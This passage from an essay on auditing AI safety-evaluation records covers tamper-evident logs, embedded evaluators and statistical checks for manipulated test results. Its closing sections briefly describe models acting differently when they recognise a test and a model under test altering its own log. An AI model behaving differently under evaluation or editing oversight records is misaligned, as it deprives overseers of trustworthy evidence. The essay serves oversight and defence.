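| Contemporaneous | An entry made before each run starts, with a time stamp the testers cannot change |
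| Original | The model's full output, before anyone shortens or reformats it |
| Accurate | A grade that matches what happened in the transcript |
| Complete | All 1,000 runs, plus any trial, crashed or abandoned runs and the reason for each |
| Consistent | Run counts and times that agree with the computers' usage records |
| Enduring | A backup of the transcripts and the model outside the testing team's control |
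| Available | Working software with which an auditor can open the transcripts and repeat the test |

### Catching three kinds of manipulation

Suppose an employee deletes ten successful runs from an evaluation with 207 successes in 1,000 runs. The success rate falls from 20.7% to 19.9% (197 in 990), and the developer avoids its promised safeguards. An auditor with the test plan would notice that ten runs were missing. A more careful employee would replace them with ten new failures, which restores the total to 1,000 and lowers the rate to 19.7%. But the log of started runs would then have at least 1,010 entries instead of the planned 1,000.

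If the employee had edited that log too, the auditor could check it against usage records kept by another department or a cloud computing company. Par's raw material records and Ranbaxy's gate log exposed false records in the same way.

Changing the grader can lower the score without deleting anything. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. Suppose the original grader counts a run as a success if the model breaks into the target computer. After seeing the results, the team switches to a grader that also requires the model to steal a file. The switch turns 39 successes into failures and lowers the success rate to 16.8%.

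Either definition could be reasonable, but the team chose the second after seeing the results and did not disclose the change. The auditor would compare the grader the team used with the version named in the test plan, then run the planned version on the stored transcripts and get 20.7%.

If people did the grading, the auditor could ask someone else to regrade a sample. All 39 changed grades are among the 832 reported failures, so the auditor should draw the sample from those. A random sample of 100 reported failures would miss all 39 only about 0.6% of the time.

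The developer might also repeat the whole test and report only the lowest score. If every run has a 21% chance of success, a test of 1,000 runs will still come in below 20% about one time in five. With q as the chance that one test comes in below the limit, the chance that at least one of k tests does is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

This is about 69% for five tests. The records of the reported test could be perfect even if other tests went unreported, so an auditor needs to see every test of that model. Records of computer usage can reveal the unreported tests. If each run takes 50,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), a reported test of 1,000 runs should have used 50 million. A usage record of 250 million tokens suggests five tests.

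The explanation could be innocent, since engineers often need trial runs to fix their test software. The developer should therefore label trial runs before they start, just as drug laboratories should set rules for repeat analyses in advance.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint. With the common SHA-256 standard, the fingerprint is 64 characters long, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different one. A developer can link the fingerprints of its runs in a chain:

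hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, and each fingerprint hᵢ depends on the record of run i and the fingerprint before it. If someone changes the record of run 412, every fingerprint from 412 to 1,000 changes.

A developer that controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate the chain, so its software should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider at short intervals. The outsider can't read the transcripts from the fingerprints but can later tell whether the log has changed. A digital signature on each entry would also show whose key signed it.

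Some transcripts may contain working instructions for an attack, so a developer will not want to share them all. If the developer arranges the transcripts' fingerprints in a tree, it can prove to an auditor that one transcript belongs to the set of 1,000 by supplying about ten other fingerprints, without showing the other 999 transcripts.

Fingerprinting transcripts costs very little. At about 200 kilobytes each, 1,000 transcripts take up 200 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can fingerprint in seconds. Storing old models and paying people to read transcripts would cost far more.

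A hash chain shows only whether a record changed after it entered the log. If an employee runs the model on a computer that does not keep the log, the chain will contain no trace of the run. A related problem is confirming that the reported model and grader were the ones used in the test, and attested hardware can help an auditor do this. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of what it ran.

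The auditor would still have to trust the chipmaker. The statement also would not show whether the developer had run other tests elsewhere, so ruling out deception throughout a company is much harder than protecting one log. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding research and pilot projects to make their two highest levels of assurance technically feasible and affordable.

### Evaluators inside the company

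AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says the company has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company computers and office space, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms.

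| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, except in certain categories | OpenAI approves the employees, and Apollo can ask for others |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
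| Commenting on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Two of OpenAI's other agreements are closer to a data audit. METR will examine samples of transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. The fourth organization, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so it is more of a contractor than an inspector.

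Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

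The rule on employees' statements matters most for detecting fraud, because insiders exposed the frauds at Able and Ranbaxy. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo about deleted runs and OpenAI did not confirm it, Apollo would need the logs to prove it. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

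A resident team reduces the need for surprise visits because it can ask to see a randomly chosen run the same day. The arrangement would still need a legal right of entry and a ban on deleting records to work like an FDA inspection. Anthropic compared its program to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

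### Screening scores and transcripts

An auditor can also look for statistical signs of fabrication. In the cyberattack test, a program could compare all 499,500 pairs of transcripts for long identical passages. Two attempts at the same task may start alike, but models usually generate text with some randomness, so a long match suggests copying. Long matches could also occur without copying if the developer had turned the randomness off.

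The distribution of scores can also be suspicious. If all 200 tasks were equally hard and the model succeeded on 20.7% of attempts, it should fail all five attempts on about 63 tasks (200 × 0.793⁵). Real tasks vary in difficulty, which should raise that number. Someone inventing scores might spread the successes too evenly and leave only 30 tasks without one. But this could also happen if the test software told the model to avoid methods that had failed in earlier runs.

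This screening requires scores for each run, but developers usually publish only totals. Evaluators also have too few people to read many transcripts, so they use AI to help. During the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). As in clinical trials, a person should look more closely after an alarm before anyone imposes a penalty.

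### Sanctions without an approval to withhold

The FDA's Application Integrity Policy works by suspending reviews, so it has no direct equivalent where nobody has to review a model before release. Buyers could provide a substitute. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules. If a developer submitted false test data, an agency could then stop buying the developer's new models until auditors had checked the developer's earlier tests. As under the FDA's policy, the number of tests in doubt would depend on who was responsible for the false data.

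Personal certification would be easier to introduce. A named executive would sign a statement that the published figures match the records and that the report discloses every run. The executive could not check 1,000 transcripts personally but could make sure someone independent of the testing team had done so. The requirement would deter little misreporting unless a law or contract penalized false statements.

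To use debarment, lawmakers would have to define the work a debarred person could not do, such as running safety tests for models sold to the government. They would also have to provide for a fair hearing and a public register of debarred people. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting an oversight body revoke the accreditation, but this would not cover developers' own staff.

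Whistleblower rewards depend on large penalties. A 25% share of the maximum fine under California's SB 53 would be $250,000, compared with the $48.6 million that Dinesh Thakur received in the Ranbaxy case. The False Claims Act might already cover a developer that used false safety figures to win a federal contract.

### Objections to the comparison

Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies cooperate with the FDA partly because they need its approval for future products. American AI developers have no similar reason to accept an audit. This seriously weakens the sanctions, but good records are still useful without an approval system. An attorney general suing over a false safety claim would need them as evidence.

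An approval system would also leave problems unsolved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Record audits also partly avoid Cato's objection, because officials have less room for favoritism when checking whether a figure matches its records than when deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell.

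A more difficult objection is that AI tests lack agreed endpoints. A bioequivalence study has fixed limits, while AI developers mostly choose their own tasks and thresholds. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests of imagined AI dangers to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An audit can confirm that a developer reported a test honestly even if the test was poorly chosen. Registering the tasks, grader and threshold in advance would prevent the developer from changing them to suit the results.

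Regulators can define acceptable evidence without testing everything a system might do. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering benchmark tests followed by confirmation in real or realistic clinical conditions, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper does not commit the agency to this approach. A medical device also has a much narrower purpose than a general-purpose model.

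Models also change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each audit to expire when its main assumptions stop being true. Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company changes a drug's formulation after a bioequivalence study. A digital fingerprint of the model file can show whether the released model is identical to the tested one, a more exact check than comparing tablets. But new instructions or tools can make the same model more dangerous, so the record must cover them too.

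There may be too few people to audit AI safety evaluations. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

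Standard records would let a small team check more tests, and random selection would keep developers from predicting which ones. Neither would quickly produce experienced auditors. The shortage of experienced auditors also makes their independence harder to protect. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and setting waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

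The comparison's main weakness is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently, while a tablet has the same contents in a study as in a pharmacy. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behavior. Comparing test transcripts with records of ordinary use can help evaluators detect such differences, and Apollo plans to examine models' behavior inside OpenAI as well as in tests. This approach might still miss dangerous behavior that ordinary use rarely prompts.

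Models can also help write the test software, grade the answers and summarize the results. If a model under test can change its own log, the log is not independent evidence. The developer can reduce this risk by blocking the model's access to the logging system and having people check a sample of grades. A separate model could do some of the checking, but similar models may make the same mistakes.

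### What is easier to check in AI

An auditor of an AI test can load the saved model and run the same tasks again, whereas an auditor of a bioequivalence study cannot go back and watch the volunteers take their tablets. Suppose the developer reported a success rate of 16.8% and the auditor gets 21.0%. If every run had the same chance of success, fewer than 2% of pairs of honest tests would differ by that much.

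Repeating the test would not catch the employee who deleted ten runs. The deletion changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and two tests of this size often differ by one or two points even when nobody has altered the results. The auditor would need the original log to detect a small change that moved the result across the threshold.

Some AI tests are also hard to repeat. A task may depend on a website that has changed, or the developer may have deleted the old model. Saving the model and a copy of the test environment would solve much of this problem. The developer would have to guard both, since a saved model without its safeguards could be dangerous if someone stole it.
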